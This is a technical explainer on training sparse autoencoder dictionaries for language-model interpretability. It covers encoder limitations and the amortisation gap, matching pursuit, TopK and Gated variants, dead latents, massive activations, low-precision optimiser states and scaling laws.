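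Subtracting a threshold of 0.8 from the first latent's score fixes this case, because the score falls to zero and only the second latent is active. But if the first feature is present alone at strength 0.8, so that the input is (0.8, 0), the first latent's score is again 0.8. The threshold removes it and leaves only the second latent active, at 0.64. The threshold also fails when the second feature has strength 2, because the first latent then scores 1.6 and is still falsely active after the subtraction. The encoder treats each score separately, so it can't distinguish a score of 0.8 produced by the latent's own feature from one produced by overlap with another. Matching pursuit gets all these inputs right because it subtracts the best match from the input before scoring the other latents again.

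A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest scores, gives the right answer here if k is 1. But if k is set to 2 because other inputs contain both features, the encoder activates both latents again.

Learned weights do better than any threshold in this example. With encoder rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3), the scores for (0.8, 0.6) are exactly 0 and 1, and the encoder recovers every combination of the two features. These rows form the inverse of the dictionary matrix, which is invertible because the example has only two latents in two dimensions. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions has no inverse.

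### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the best codes that a given encoder can produce and the best codes that exist. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE with a linear encoder followed by ReLU must have this gap if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. The theorem covers cases in which an ideal solver could recover every code, so the gap is due to the encoder.

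To prove this, suppose an encoder recovers every allowed code exactly. When only feature 1 is active, latent 1's score must equal the feature's strength, and latent 2's score must be zero or negative so that the ReLU sets it to zero. The same holds in reverse when only feature 2 is active. When both are active, the scores add, because everything before the ReLU is linear. Latent 1's score must still equal the strength of feature 1, so feature 2 can't contribute anything to it, not even a negative amount. Repeating this for every pair shows that no feature can affect another feature's latent, so the map from n features to n scores must have rank n. But the features pass through a d-dimensional activation on the way, which limits the rank to d. Since d is smaller than n, no such encoder exists.

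In the triangle from the first section, for example, the simple readout gives the wrong strengths when two features are active, although a better decoder could recover the correct ones.

The theorem does not quantify the gap. Its standard is perfect recovery of every possible sparse code, including combinations that may never occur in real data. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work reached more favourable conclusions under a weaker standard. In that work, a one-layer encoder recovers most codes with high probability if the codes come from a suitable random distribution and the encoder's weights start close enough to the true dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion to the work of Costa and colleagues, cites further theory in which such shallow encoders are good enough to learn the dictionary.

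O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They compared the SAE with three alternatives: a model whose encoder was an MLP with a hidden layer, sparse coding by gradient descent on each input's strengths, and an ordinary SAE whose strengths were optimised after training with its dictionary held fixed. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and their matched latents, where 1 is perfect.

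When the encoders learned from the true codes, the largest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. When the methods had only the true dictionary, optimising the strengths for each input did best. When the methods had to learn both, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others on the codes, and about 10% higher than the SAE on the dictionary. However, that last experiment had only about 1,000 training examples, and having to generalise from so few puts an encoder at a disadvantage it would not have with billions of tokens.

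In a larger test with known codes, which used 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 500,000 examples, the MLP's advantage over the SAE was slightly greater. Making some features much more common than others, as in real text, reduced the lead of sparse coding but did not change the ranking of the methods.

The evidence from a real language model is more mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on 406 million tokens of activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, where d is 768. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 latents from each dictionary, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which examples would activate the latent. The F1 score summarises how accurate these predictions were.

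| Encoder | Normalised MSE | Active latents per token | Dead latents | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | 0% | about 0.6 |

Sparse coding, which had performed best on synthetic data, produced latents that were no more interpretable than the SAE's. Its reconstruction error was higher, but it also used about half as many latents, so the two reconstructions are hard to compare. Its count of 19 active latents excludes many activations that fell below 0.00001 but never reached zero. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the weak result to an implementation they had not optimised for this scale.

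The MLP did better than the SAE on error, sparsity and interpretability, but it had more dead latents and a much larger encoder. Its hidden layer had 8,448 units, so encoding a token took 11.5 times as many multiplications as with the SAE. That is less computation than 100 steps of sparse coding, but it would still be a large increase over the SAE for a dictionary of 16.8 million latents. O'Neill and colleagues don't know why the MLP's latents were so much easier to describe. They tested only a ReLU SAE on GPT-2, and left TopK and other newer designs to future work.

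### Learned dictionaries with iterative encoders

A simple way to reduce the gap is to train an ordinary SAE, keep its decoder and replace its encoder with an iterative solver. This needs no retraining, and a researcher can use the slow solver only on the tokens of interest. The solver improves the codes but does not change the dictionary, which training has adapted to what the one-step encoder can detect. Costa and colleagues argue that this adaptation favours nearly perpendicular directions. If two features of the subject model have strongly overlapping directions, the SAE may never have learned them.

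Costa and colleagues therefore put the iterative solver into training. Their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) runs a fixed number of matching pursuit steps with the current dictionary, then updates the dictionary by gradient descent on the reconstruction error. Having no separate encoder halves the number of parameters, but each selected latent requires a dense multiplication. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of SAEs on synthetic data, describes MP-SAE as a TopK SAE that selects its k latents in series instead of in parallel.

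On images of handwritten digits, with a dictionary of 1,000 latents, Costa and colleagues found that MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every level of sparsity they tried. With ten active latents, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other SAEs levelled off. MP-SAE's directions overlapped more than the other SAEs' across the whole dictionary, but the directions it used for any one image overlapped less. We would expect this pattern from an encoder that subtracts each match before selecting the next.

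*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests MP-SAE on a synthetic hierarchy of 20 features, in which some "child" features occur only with their "parent". The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the parent's direction into the child's latent, as if a latent for dogs also contained the direction for animals. MP-SAE exactly recovered all the directions when features on the same level overlapped little or not at all, but every method did badly when the overlap was strong.

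However, this success is not evidence about the amortisation gap, because the hierarchy has 20 features in 20 dimensions, and a one-step encoder can read them all exactly where they are perpendicular. The ordinary SAEs probably failed because their training rewards using fewer latents, and merging the latents for a parent and child reduces the count by one. The experimenters held those SAEs to an average of 1.36 active latents per input, whereas MP-SAE could keep adding latents until the residual was small.

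The same work also trained MP-SAEs on real vision models, with dictionaries 25 times as wide as the activations. Training on DINOv2 took 50 passes over 1.3 million images, or about 17 billion activations. MP-SAE again explained more of the variance at the same sparsity. An iterative encoder can therefore process billions of activations when the dictionary is moderately wide. The evidence on language is much thinner. It comes from a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on children's stories, and the dictionary was only four times as wide as the activations.

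MP-SAEs did have a practical advantage in those tests. Adding more latents to a trained MP-SAE's code always reduced the error, even beyond the 100 used in training, whereas a TopK SAE's error rose sharply past that point. Researchers could thus choose the sparsity separately for each token, or keep adding latents until the error is acceptable, without training several SAEs.

Matching pursuit is greedy and never reconsiders a choice, so it can miss the best combination of directions. If we add a third direction, (0, 1), to our example, the input (1, 1) is exactly the sum of the first and third directions. But matching pursuit starts with the second direction, (0.8, 0.6), because it has the largest inner product with the input, 1.4, and some error remains after two steps. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that matching pursuit is not globally optimal, and presents MP-SAE as a way to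 study hierarchical features, not as a generally superior design.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) proposes the matched filter SAE, a related method that needs less compute. It maps the activation into a learned space, scores every direction there once, as in the first step of matching pursuit, and keeps the k directions with the highest scores. It uses the same amount of compute as a TopK SAE of equal width, but because it doesn't update the residual between selections, it can still select two overlapping latents for one feature.

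### Compressing attention caches

Zhao and colleagues use an iterative encoder to save memory while a language model generates text. The attention blocks store vectors called keys and values for every earlier token, so this cache grows with the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues replace each stored vector with a sparse code of 16 latents from a fixed dictionary of 32,768.

In preliminary experiments, they found that training an SAE's encoder and decoder together could be unstable and gave poor reconstructions with so few latents, so they switched to a form of matching pursuit that never selects the same latent twice, and trained only the dictionary. Orthogonal matching pursuit gave comparable accuracy, but its repeated least-squares steps were poorly suited to their hardware.

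On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored an average of 44.07 with its full cache and 44.61 with the cache compressed fourfold. A second version first approximates every token with three latents, then uses all 16 for the most relevant tenth of the tokens. It compressed the cache 15-fold, and the model scored 44.56. The score fell to 43.65 when Zhao and colleagues also converted the model to integer arithmetic.

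These compression ratios leave out the 64 dictionaries themselves, one for keys and one for values in each of 32 layers. If their directions have 128 numbers, the width of one attention head's key, the dictionaries take about 270 MB at 8 bits per number, roughly twice as much as the uncompressed cache for 1,000 tokens. This fits Zhao and colleagues' estimates for a conventional processor, where compression increases the time per generated token from 184 to 190 milliseconds for a text of 1,000 tokens but reduces it from 632 to 217 milliseconds for 256,000 tokens. They calculated these times from a model of the hardware rather than measuring them on a device. Their headline savings at 256,000 tokens, 4.4 times in latency and 6.8 times in energy, also depend on flash memory that can do arithmetic where the data are stored.

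The accuracy results show that gradient descent can train a dictionary for an iterative encoder on a current language model, and that the codes preserve enough information for the model to perform these tasks. Zhao and colleagues had no reason to check whether the latents were interpretable. Their problem was also far smaller. Sixteen steps over 32,768 latents at a width of 128 take about 1.3 × 10⁸ operations per vector, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what matching pursuit would need per activation in our budget.

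For a very wide dictionary, a hybrid method could reduce compute by having a learned encoder shortlist perhaps 10,000 latents and running matching pursuit only among those. A hundred steps of matching pursuit would then add about 6% to the compute needed for the encoder's single dense multiplication. Matching pursuit could remove false activations from the shortlist, but it could not recover a latent the encoder had left out.

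## How is a dictionary with millions of entries trained?

An SAE has only two layers, and gradient descent trains it in much the same way as any other network. This method works for a few thousand latents. With millions of latents, the L1 penalty distorts the strengths, most latents may end up unused, and no single processor can hold the dictionary. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained dictionaries of more than ten million latents in 2024 but handled these problems differently.

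### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of shuffled activations. Some of these can be reused from earlier steps. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov) found that replaying a stored buffer of activations preserves quality if the buffer is varied enough.

The software first rescales the activations. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic multiplied them all by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equals d. Gao and colleagues subtracted from each activation the mean of its d numbers, then divided the result by its length. Unlike multiplying by one constant, dividing each activation by its length stops the longest activations from dominating the loss.

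The SAE then computes the scores E(x − b) + c, the strengths z and the reconstruction x̂, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. If latent i is active on this token, the gradient for its direction dᵢ is −2zᵢe, as in the previous section, and the gradient for its encoder row is

−2(dᵢ · e)(x − b).

Training moves against the gradient, so the direction dᵢ shifts towards the error. If dᵢ points roughly the same way as the error, the latent was too weak, and its encoder row shifts towards x − b so that it responds more strongly to similar activations in future. If the latent is inactive, both gradients are zero and the latent doesn't change.

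The software averages the gradients over the batch and passes them to Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients still move at a useful rate. After the update, the software rescales every direction to length 1. Gao and colleagues also kept a moving average of all the weights, which let them use slightly higher learning rates.

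Very sparse latents cause a problem with Adam, which adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If a latent is active on one token in a batch of 131,072, averaging shrinks its gradient by a factor of 131,072, and the constant may then be larger than the gradient. Gao and colleagues reduced the constant to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and further in some of the largest runs. When they moved to GPT-4, they also had to limit the size of the gradients, because training became unstable at higher learning rates.

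### Replacing the L1 penalty

Gao and colleagues measured how much the L1 penalty shrinks the activation strengths of latents in trained SAEs. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs trained with L1, the best strengths were higher on average than those the encoder produced, as expected if the penalty shrinks them.

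The penalty causes trouble because the encoder's output has two jobs. It determines which latents are active, where pressure towards zero is useful, and how strong they are, where the same pressure only adds error. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the jobs between two sets of scores:

g = E₁(x − b) + c₁ and m = ReLU(E₂(x − b) + c₂)

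Latent i takes the strength mᵢ if gᵢ is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂(ReLU(g))‖².

The penalty applies only to the gate scores g, so it no longer shrinks the strengths m. No gradient passes through an on-off gate, so the last term requires the positive gate scores to reconstruct the activation by themselves, using a copy of the decoder that this term can't change. Running the decoder a second time increases the compute per training step by 50%. The second encoder adds almost no parameters, because each row of E₂ is a rescaled copy of the matching row of E₁.

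Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs that were 50% wider, so that both used the same training compute. The Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better at every level of sparsity, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and typically needed half as many active latents to reconstruct them similarly well. Raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

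With shared rows, a Gated SAE is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a different activation function, JumpReLU, which leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise. Each latent learns its own threshold. A tiny change in θ usually doesn't change the output, so the true gradient with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere and training has to use an approximation.

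TopK removes the penalty altogether. The encoder is

z = TopK(E(x − b)),

where TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the squared error. The researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that happens to produce it. According to Gao and colleagues, this is the same as JumpReLU with a threshold recomputed for each token so that exactly k latents pass.

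Using the same k for every token is wasteful if some tokens involve more features than others. BatchTopK instead keeps the k × B largest scores across a batch of B tokens, so complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones. After training, it replaces this rule with a fixed threshold estimated during training, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

The table shows each function applied to four scores on each of two tokens. The ReLU encoder here has learned to subtract 0.5 from each score.

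| Activation function | Token A, scores 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | Token B, scores 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU after subtracting 0.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK drops a strong latent on token A and keeps a weak one on token B. In this case, BatchTopK gives the same result as JumpReLU without learning a threshold for each latent.

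On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave lower error than ReLU or JumpReLU at the same sparsity, and about the same error as Gated. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. They ran all the competing methods themselves, and training methods for JumpReLU have changed since.

Shrinkage explains only part of ReLU's disadvantage. When Gao and colleagues replaced the ReLU SAE's strengths with the best possible ones, the error fell but stayed above TopK's. The remaining difference must come from the directions or the choice of latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also point out that training with L1 can leave an SAE with worse directions, which rescaling the strengths can't fix.

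### Latents that never become active

A latent that is inactive on every token gets no gradient, so it can't move to a position where it would be useful. Barez and colleagues list several possible causes of this inactivity. The latent may start out pointing at a region with few activations, a strong sparsity penalty may switch it off early, or other latents may already represent the common patterns.

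Dead latents become more common as dictionaries grow. In the three dictionaries Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of latents were dead in the one with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead in a GPT-2 dictionary with 2 million latents when they did nothing to prevent them. Dead latents use as much memory and encoding compute as live ones but contribute nothing.

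In 2023, Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them, which meant periodically resetting them to point towards activations the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues used two other measures.

They initialized E as a scaled copy of Dᵀ, with each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, and then let the two change independently. Each latent therefore responds at first to activations that contain its own direction. This probably helps because a latent with unrelated encoder and decoder directions would at first add something irrelevant to the reconstruction whenever it was active, and training would weaken it until it switched off. The initial encoder also has the same form as the first step of iterative soft thresholding, so the SAE begins with a crude but sensible sparse coder.

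The other measure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. During training, the software marks a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. On each token it takes the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses their strengths z_aux to reconstruct what the live latents missed:

e = x − x̂

ê = Dz_aux

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α typically 1/32.

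The auxiliary loss gives the dead latents a gradient that pushes them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary reconstructs badly. It adds only about 10% to the compute, because the encoder has already computed the dead latents' scores. At large scale, the loss very occasionally produced invalid numbers, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero whenever this occurred so that the run wouldn't collapse.

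With both measures, 7% of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. In tests on GPT-2, most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining the two measures.

The 10-million-token rule can misclassify latents for rare features as dead. If a feature occurs independently on one token in 100 million, a latent that detects it perfectly still has a 90% chance of being inactive over any given 10 million tokens. The software would usually mark this latent as dead, and AuxK would then start pulling it towards some other part of the error. Gao and colleagues therefore regard one token in 10 million as roughly the minimum frequency in their dictionaries, although the small α may let some latents stay below it. Some of the 65% of latents counted as dead in Anthropic's largest dictionary could likewise be working latents for very rare features, but we can't tell how many from the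 count.

### Dead before training starts

AuxK leaves many latents dead on some subject models. Simon, Adams and Zou trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on language, vision, protein and genomic models (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

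They traced the difference to a constant offset in the activations. Suppose one coordinate is close to 1,000 on every token, while the others vary by about 1. An encoder row with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts with a score of about −10 on every token, and the other coordinates vary too little to cancel it. A row with a weight of +0.01 starts with about +10 and is active on every token. Most latents are therefore permanently on or off before training begins.

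Simon and colleagues measure the offset by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the overall size of the variation around it. If the encoder rows start in random directions, the share of latents whose scores are negative on all of N tokens is about

Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for N = 100,000. For γ = 1 the formula gives almost no dead latents. It gives 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, and it can never exceed 50%, since half the rows point towards the mean.

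TopK leaves many more latents dead, because a latent must also score higher than the latents that happen to align best with the mean. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the corresponding formula gives 98% dead at γ = 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for negative scores and 0.89 for TopK.

Dead latents that have positive scores but are outranked by other latents usually revive within about 200,000 steps, as the higher-ranked latents weaken. Those with negative scores get no gradient even from AuxK, because it also applies ReLU. They can revive only when the offset b has learned the mean, which is slow when the mean is large. On synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

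Setting b to the centre of the activations before training reduced the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3. The revived latents were also useful. On ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73.

Centring the activations was not enough to eliminate dead latents for the genomic model Evo1, where four of 4,096 principal components contain 99% of the variance. Only latents aligned with those few directions can be among the top k. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction removed the dead latents.

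Gao and colleagues had already started b at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which extreme values affect less than the mean. The encoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has no such term, but this probably doesn't explain why 65% of the latents in its largest dictionary were dead. The predicted share of dead latents in a ReLU SAE does not depend on the number of latents, yet only 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, which was trained on the same layer. Simon and colleagues could also train an SAE with no dead latents on every language model they tried. The offset is mainly a danger for vision and biology models, but very wide dictionaries for language models still need the other precautions.

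### Splitting the work over 512 processors

Gao and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on batches of 131,072 tokens, while others typically used 2,048 or 4,096. Training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 steps at that size, compared with nearly 10 million at 4,096. Processors exchange data at every step, so they spend less of their time communicating when batches are larger. On GPT-2, the batch size made little difference to the final error once the other settings suited it.

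A team can split a deep network by giving each processor some of the layers, but an SAE has only two. For the largest dictionary, Gao and colleagues split each layer into 512 parts, so each part contained 32,768 latents. TopK complicates this arrangement, because whether a latent is active depends on scores held elsewhere. A step therefore goes as follows:

1. Each processor computes the scores of its own latents.
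2. It sends its highest scores to the others.
3. All of them work out which k latents have the highest scores across the whole dictionary.
4. Each processor decodes those of its latents that made the list, and the processors add up their contributions to get x̂.

If every processor sent its k best candidates for each token, the processors would exchange 512 × k scores to choose k. Gao and colleagues reduced this number by capping the number of candidates from each part of the dictionary.

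They also avoided most of the arithmetic. A straightforward implementation needs six dense n-by-d multiplications per token. We budgeted for five because we left out the gradient for b. If only k latents are active, five of the six are unnecessary.

| Operation | Multiplications per token, dense | Multiplications per token, sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the scores | n × d | n × d |
| Reconstruct the activation | n × d | k × d |
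| Gradient for the decoder | n × d | k × d |
| Gradient for the strengths | n × d | k × d |
| Gradient for the encoder | n × d | k × d |
| Gradient for b | n × d | One n-by-d product for the whole batch |

Standard software for matrix multiplication does not skip zeros efficiently, so Gao and colleagues wrote their own kernels, or low-level programs for graphics processors. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. Another multiplies two dense matrices but computes only the entries needed for the active latents. When computing the gradient for b, the software can add up the gradients of the scores over the batch before multiplying by the encoder, because b is the same for every token. This takes one multiplication per batch instead of one per token.

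In theory, the kernels reduce computation by a factor of six. In practice, a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest scale, because the kernels also reduce memory traffic. The encoder still needs one dense multiplication, because the software has to compute every score to find the largest. The scores also take up much of the memory. With 16.8 million latents and 131,072 tokens, they occupy 4.4 TB at 16 bits, or 8.6 GB for each of 512 parts.

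### The runs of 2024 and later ones

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024, and OpenAI published its results on GPT-4 the same year. Both teams trained their dictionaries on residual stream activations and counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over 10 million tokens.

| | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Five sixths of the way through | Middle |
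| Activation function | TopK | ReLU with an L1 penalty |
| Latents in the largest dictionary | 16.8 million | 33.6 million |
| Training tokens | 40 billion | One pass, with the length set by scaling laws |
| Active latents per token | Fixed at k | Fewer than 300 on average |
| Dead latents | 7% | About 65% |
| Live latents | About 15.6 million | About 11.7 million |

Anthropic's dictionary was twice as wide but had fewer live latents. The subject models, layers, activation functions and training lengths all differed, so comparing the two runs can't isolate which choice made the difference. The tests on GPT-2 are better evidence for AuxK and the matched initialisation, because they changed one thing at a time. Anthropic's researchers expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

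Anthropic also multiplied each strength in the L1 penalty by the length of its direction, instead of fixing every direction's length at 1.

Both dictionaries are unfinished. OpenAI ran out of compute before its largest one converged, and it trained on texts only 64 tokens long, which Gao and colleagues thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also reported that many of the latents did not yet have a single clear meaning.

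Later runs have applied the method to larger subject models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire has since trained an SAE on activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, and its latents can steer the model's chain of thought. That run used less than a tenth as many training tokens as OpenAI's, and Goodfire does not give the dictionary's size. The run shows that an SAE can be trained on a very large model, but it adds nothing to the 2024 evidence on how to train very wide dictionaries.

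### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few coordinates. These tokens are often the first in a text, and other tokens attend to them when nothing more relevant is available. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 Small, the first token's activation is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens. Unlike the constant offsets that kill latents, these massive activations affect particular tokens, so subtracting the mean doesn't remove them.

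*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of ten language models, the first principal component contained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, largely because of massive activations. A TopK SAE must reconstruct this direction accurately, but its loss does not determine how the SAE does so.

For example, suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents 60 degrees to either side, with directions (½, √3/2) and (½, −√3/2), also reconstruct it exactly at strength 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. If k is at least 2, TopK does not favor either solution. An L1 penalty would be 10λ for the single latent and 20λ for the pair.

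The experiments matched this account. TopK SAEs trained from different starting values used different groups of latents to reconstruct the dominant direction. Removing one latent from a group broke the cancellation and damaged the subject model's predictions, so these arbitrary latents looked like the most important ones in the dictionary. On GPT-2, only 6.4% of the 50 most important latents had a close match in a second run. Adding a weak L1 penalty to TopK raised this share to 94.9%, while sparsity and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had similar problems in most of the affected models, but ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did not.

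The L1 penalty therefore did something useful that its replacements do not, which was to select among reconstructions that are otherwise equally good. Adding a weak penalty to TopK might keep most of the advantages of both. However, the dictionaries in these experiments had only four times as many latents as dimensions, and they were trained on activations from 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

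Massive activations also make reconstruction scores misleading. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction. That variance was only about 0.11% of the total, but it is where most of the information about the text would be.

The proposed fix is to remove the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back to the output. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 34% for Qwen at the same sparsity, and by between 0.8% and 4.9% for the other models tested. Leaving out the first token is simpler. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen. Developers therefore need to check whether the usual exclusions work for each subject model.

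### Fewer bits per number

The dictionary in our budget needs about 1.6 TB at 32 bits per number, and Adam's two running averages take up two thirds of that. Storing the weights at 16 bits and the averages at 8 would reduce the total to 550 GB, which would fit on seven 80 GB processors instead of 21. These figures exclude gradients and scores.

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, is the most detailed test of low-precision training on SAEs. It compares eleven combinations of precision, mostly on BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and 500 million training tokens. Using 16-bit weights or 8-bit matrix multiplication did almost no harm. Storing Adam's averages at 8 bits also looked harmless on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks and on ordinary tokens, where the explained variance fell from 0.815 to 0.806.

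The damage from using 8-bit averages appeared on the first token of each sequence. In Gemma-2-2b, this token's activation is about 14 times as long as usual, and training had excluded it. The SAE's error on these tokens was 23 times as high with 8-bit averages as with full precision. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 5.6 times as high.

The likely cause is rounding. Adam typically moves its average of the squared gradient only 0.1% of the way towards the latest value at each step. Suppose the stored average is 0.50, the latest value is 0.60, and the nearest values that 8 bits can represent are about 0.008 apart. The average should rise by 0.0001, but rounding to the nearest value returns it to 0.50, and the same happens at every later step. Stochastic rounding instead moves it up to the next value with a probability of about 1.3%, so the expected result is correct. Stochastic rounding reduced the error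 on Gemma's first tokens from 23 times the full-precision figure to 2.1 times, used no extra memory, and made each step about 1.6% slower.

Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits can also interfere with learned thresholds. A JumpReLU SAE trained this way ended up with 70 active latents per token instead of 17, with every other setting the same. Rounding appeared to erase most of the updates that should have raised the thresholds, and keeping the thresholds' averages at full precision largely fixed the problem.

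These results come from an undated post on Goodfire's sharing site, signed only with an account name and with no sign of peer review. The experiments cover one layer in each of two small models. The main 8-bit comparisons average three runs, but the diagnosis of the threshold problem is based on one run. The post reports training 1,048,576 latents on a single processor, but that run lasted 200 steps, or about 0.8 million tokens, and did not test the quality of the latents.

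The size of the damage may also differ in other settings. Training does little to make an SAE reconstruct tokens that were absent from its training data. Even at full precision, the error on first tokens rose from 2.8 to 17 times the error on ordinary tokens when the dictionary was made four times as wide.

Independent work supports this explanation. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, found that low-precision averages in language model training often round back to the same stored value, which slows the optimiser's response to new gradients. However, stochastic rounding may not be the best solution. *BReD* describes a different rounding method that kept 4-bit averages stable in small-scale language model training tests where both ordinary and stochastic rounding failed or did worse. With models of up to 3.4 billion parameters,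 its results stayed close to those with full-precision averages. Those experiments did not involve SAEs, whose latents get gradients far less often than most of a language model's weights. For now, anyone who trains a dictionary with 8-bit averages should use stochastic rounding and check the error on unusually large activations separately.

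## How fast does the cost grow, and what brings it down?

Sparse kernels and lower precision reduce the computing resources needed to train a dictionary of a given size, but only by a constant factor. The resources needed for a better dictionary outgrow this saving, because a wider dictionary takes more work per token and also needs more tokens. Researchers estimate this growth with scaling laws, which are formulas (usually power laws) fitted to many small training runs and used to predict larger ones.

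### The best loss for a budget and the loss at convergence

Gao and colleagues use L(C) for the lowest loss that any combination of width and training length achieves within a fixed compute budget. They use L(N) for the loss reached after training a fixed number of latents until the loss stops falling.

Developers of language models often plan their training runs with L(C), the lowest loss they can reach with an amount of compute C. Anthropic did the same for the SAEs it trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, adding latents means training for fewer steps. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps. Anthropic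 used this loss, which included the L1 penalty, as a proxy for quality because SAEs with a low loss tended to be interpretable, but it had little confidence that this was the best measure.

Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for dictionaries. A lower prediction loss is useful in a language model because people use its predictions, but people who train an SAE usually want the latents rather than the reconstructions. Reconstruction error is also not comparable between dictionaries of different widths, because a choice from more latents carries more information. Specifying 32 latents out of 65,536 takes about 394 bits, while specifying 32 out of 16.8 million takes about 650. The wider dictionary can therefore reach a lower error even if its latents are no more meaningful.

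The same objection applies when we compare L(N) at different widths, but L(N) at least shows what each width can achieve, without using the error to pick the width. However, it doesn't account for the compute used in training. Gao and colleagues would ideally train for a length somewhere between those used for L(N) and L(C). The choice also affects other settings, such as the learning rate, whose best value for L(N) was about a quarter of that for L(C).

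For GPT-4, their fit is

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084),

where L is the normalised MSE and C is the compute as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. Their runs lie roughly between a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of that amount. At C = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives 0.237, of which 0.147 depends on compute. Halving that part takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute. The error would then be 0.164, and a single dictionary for a single layer would have used about 4% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This extrapolates the formula more than three orders of magnitude beyond the runs behind it, so it shows how slow the improvement is and shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

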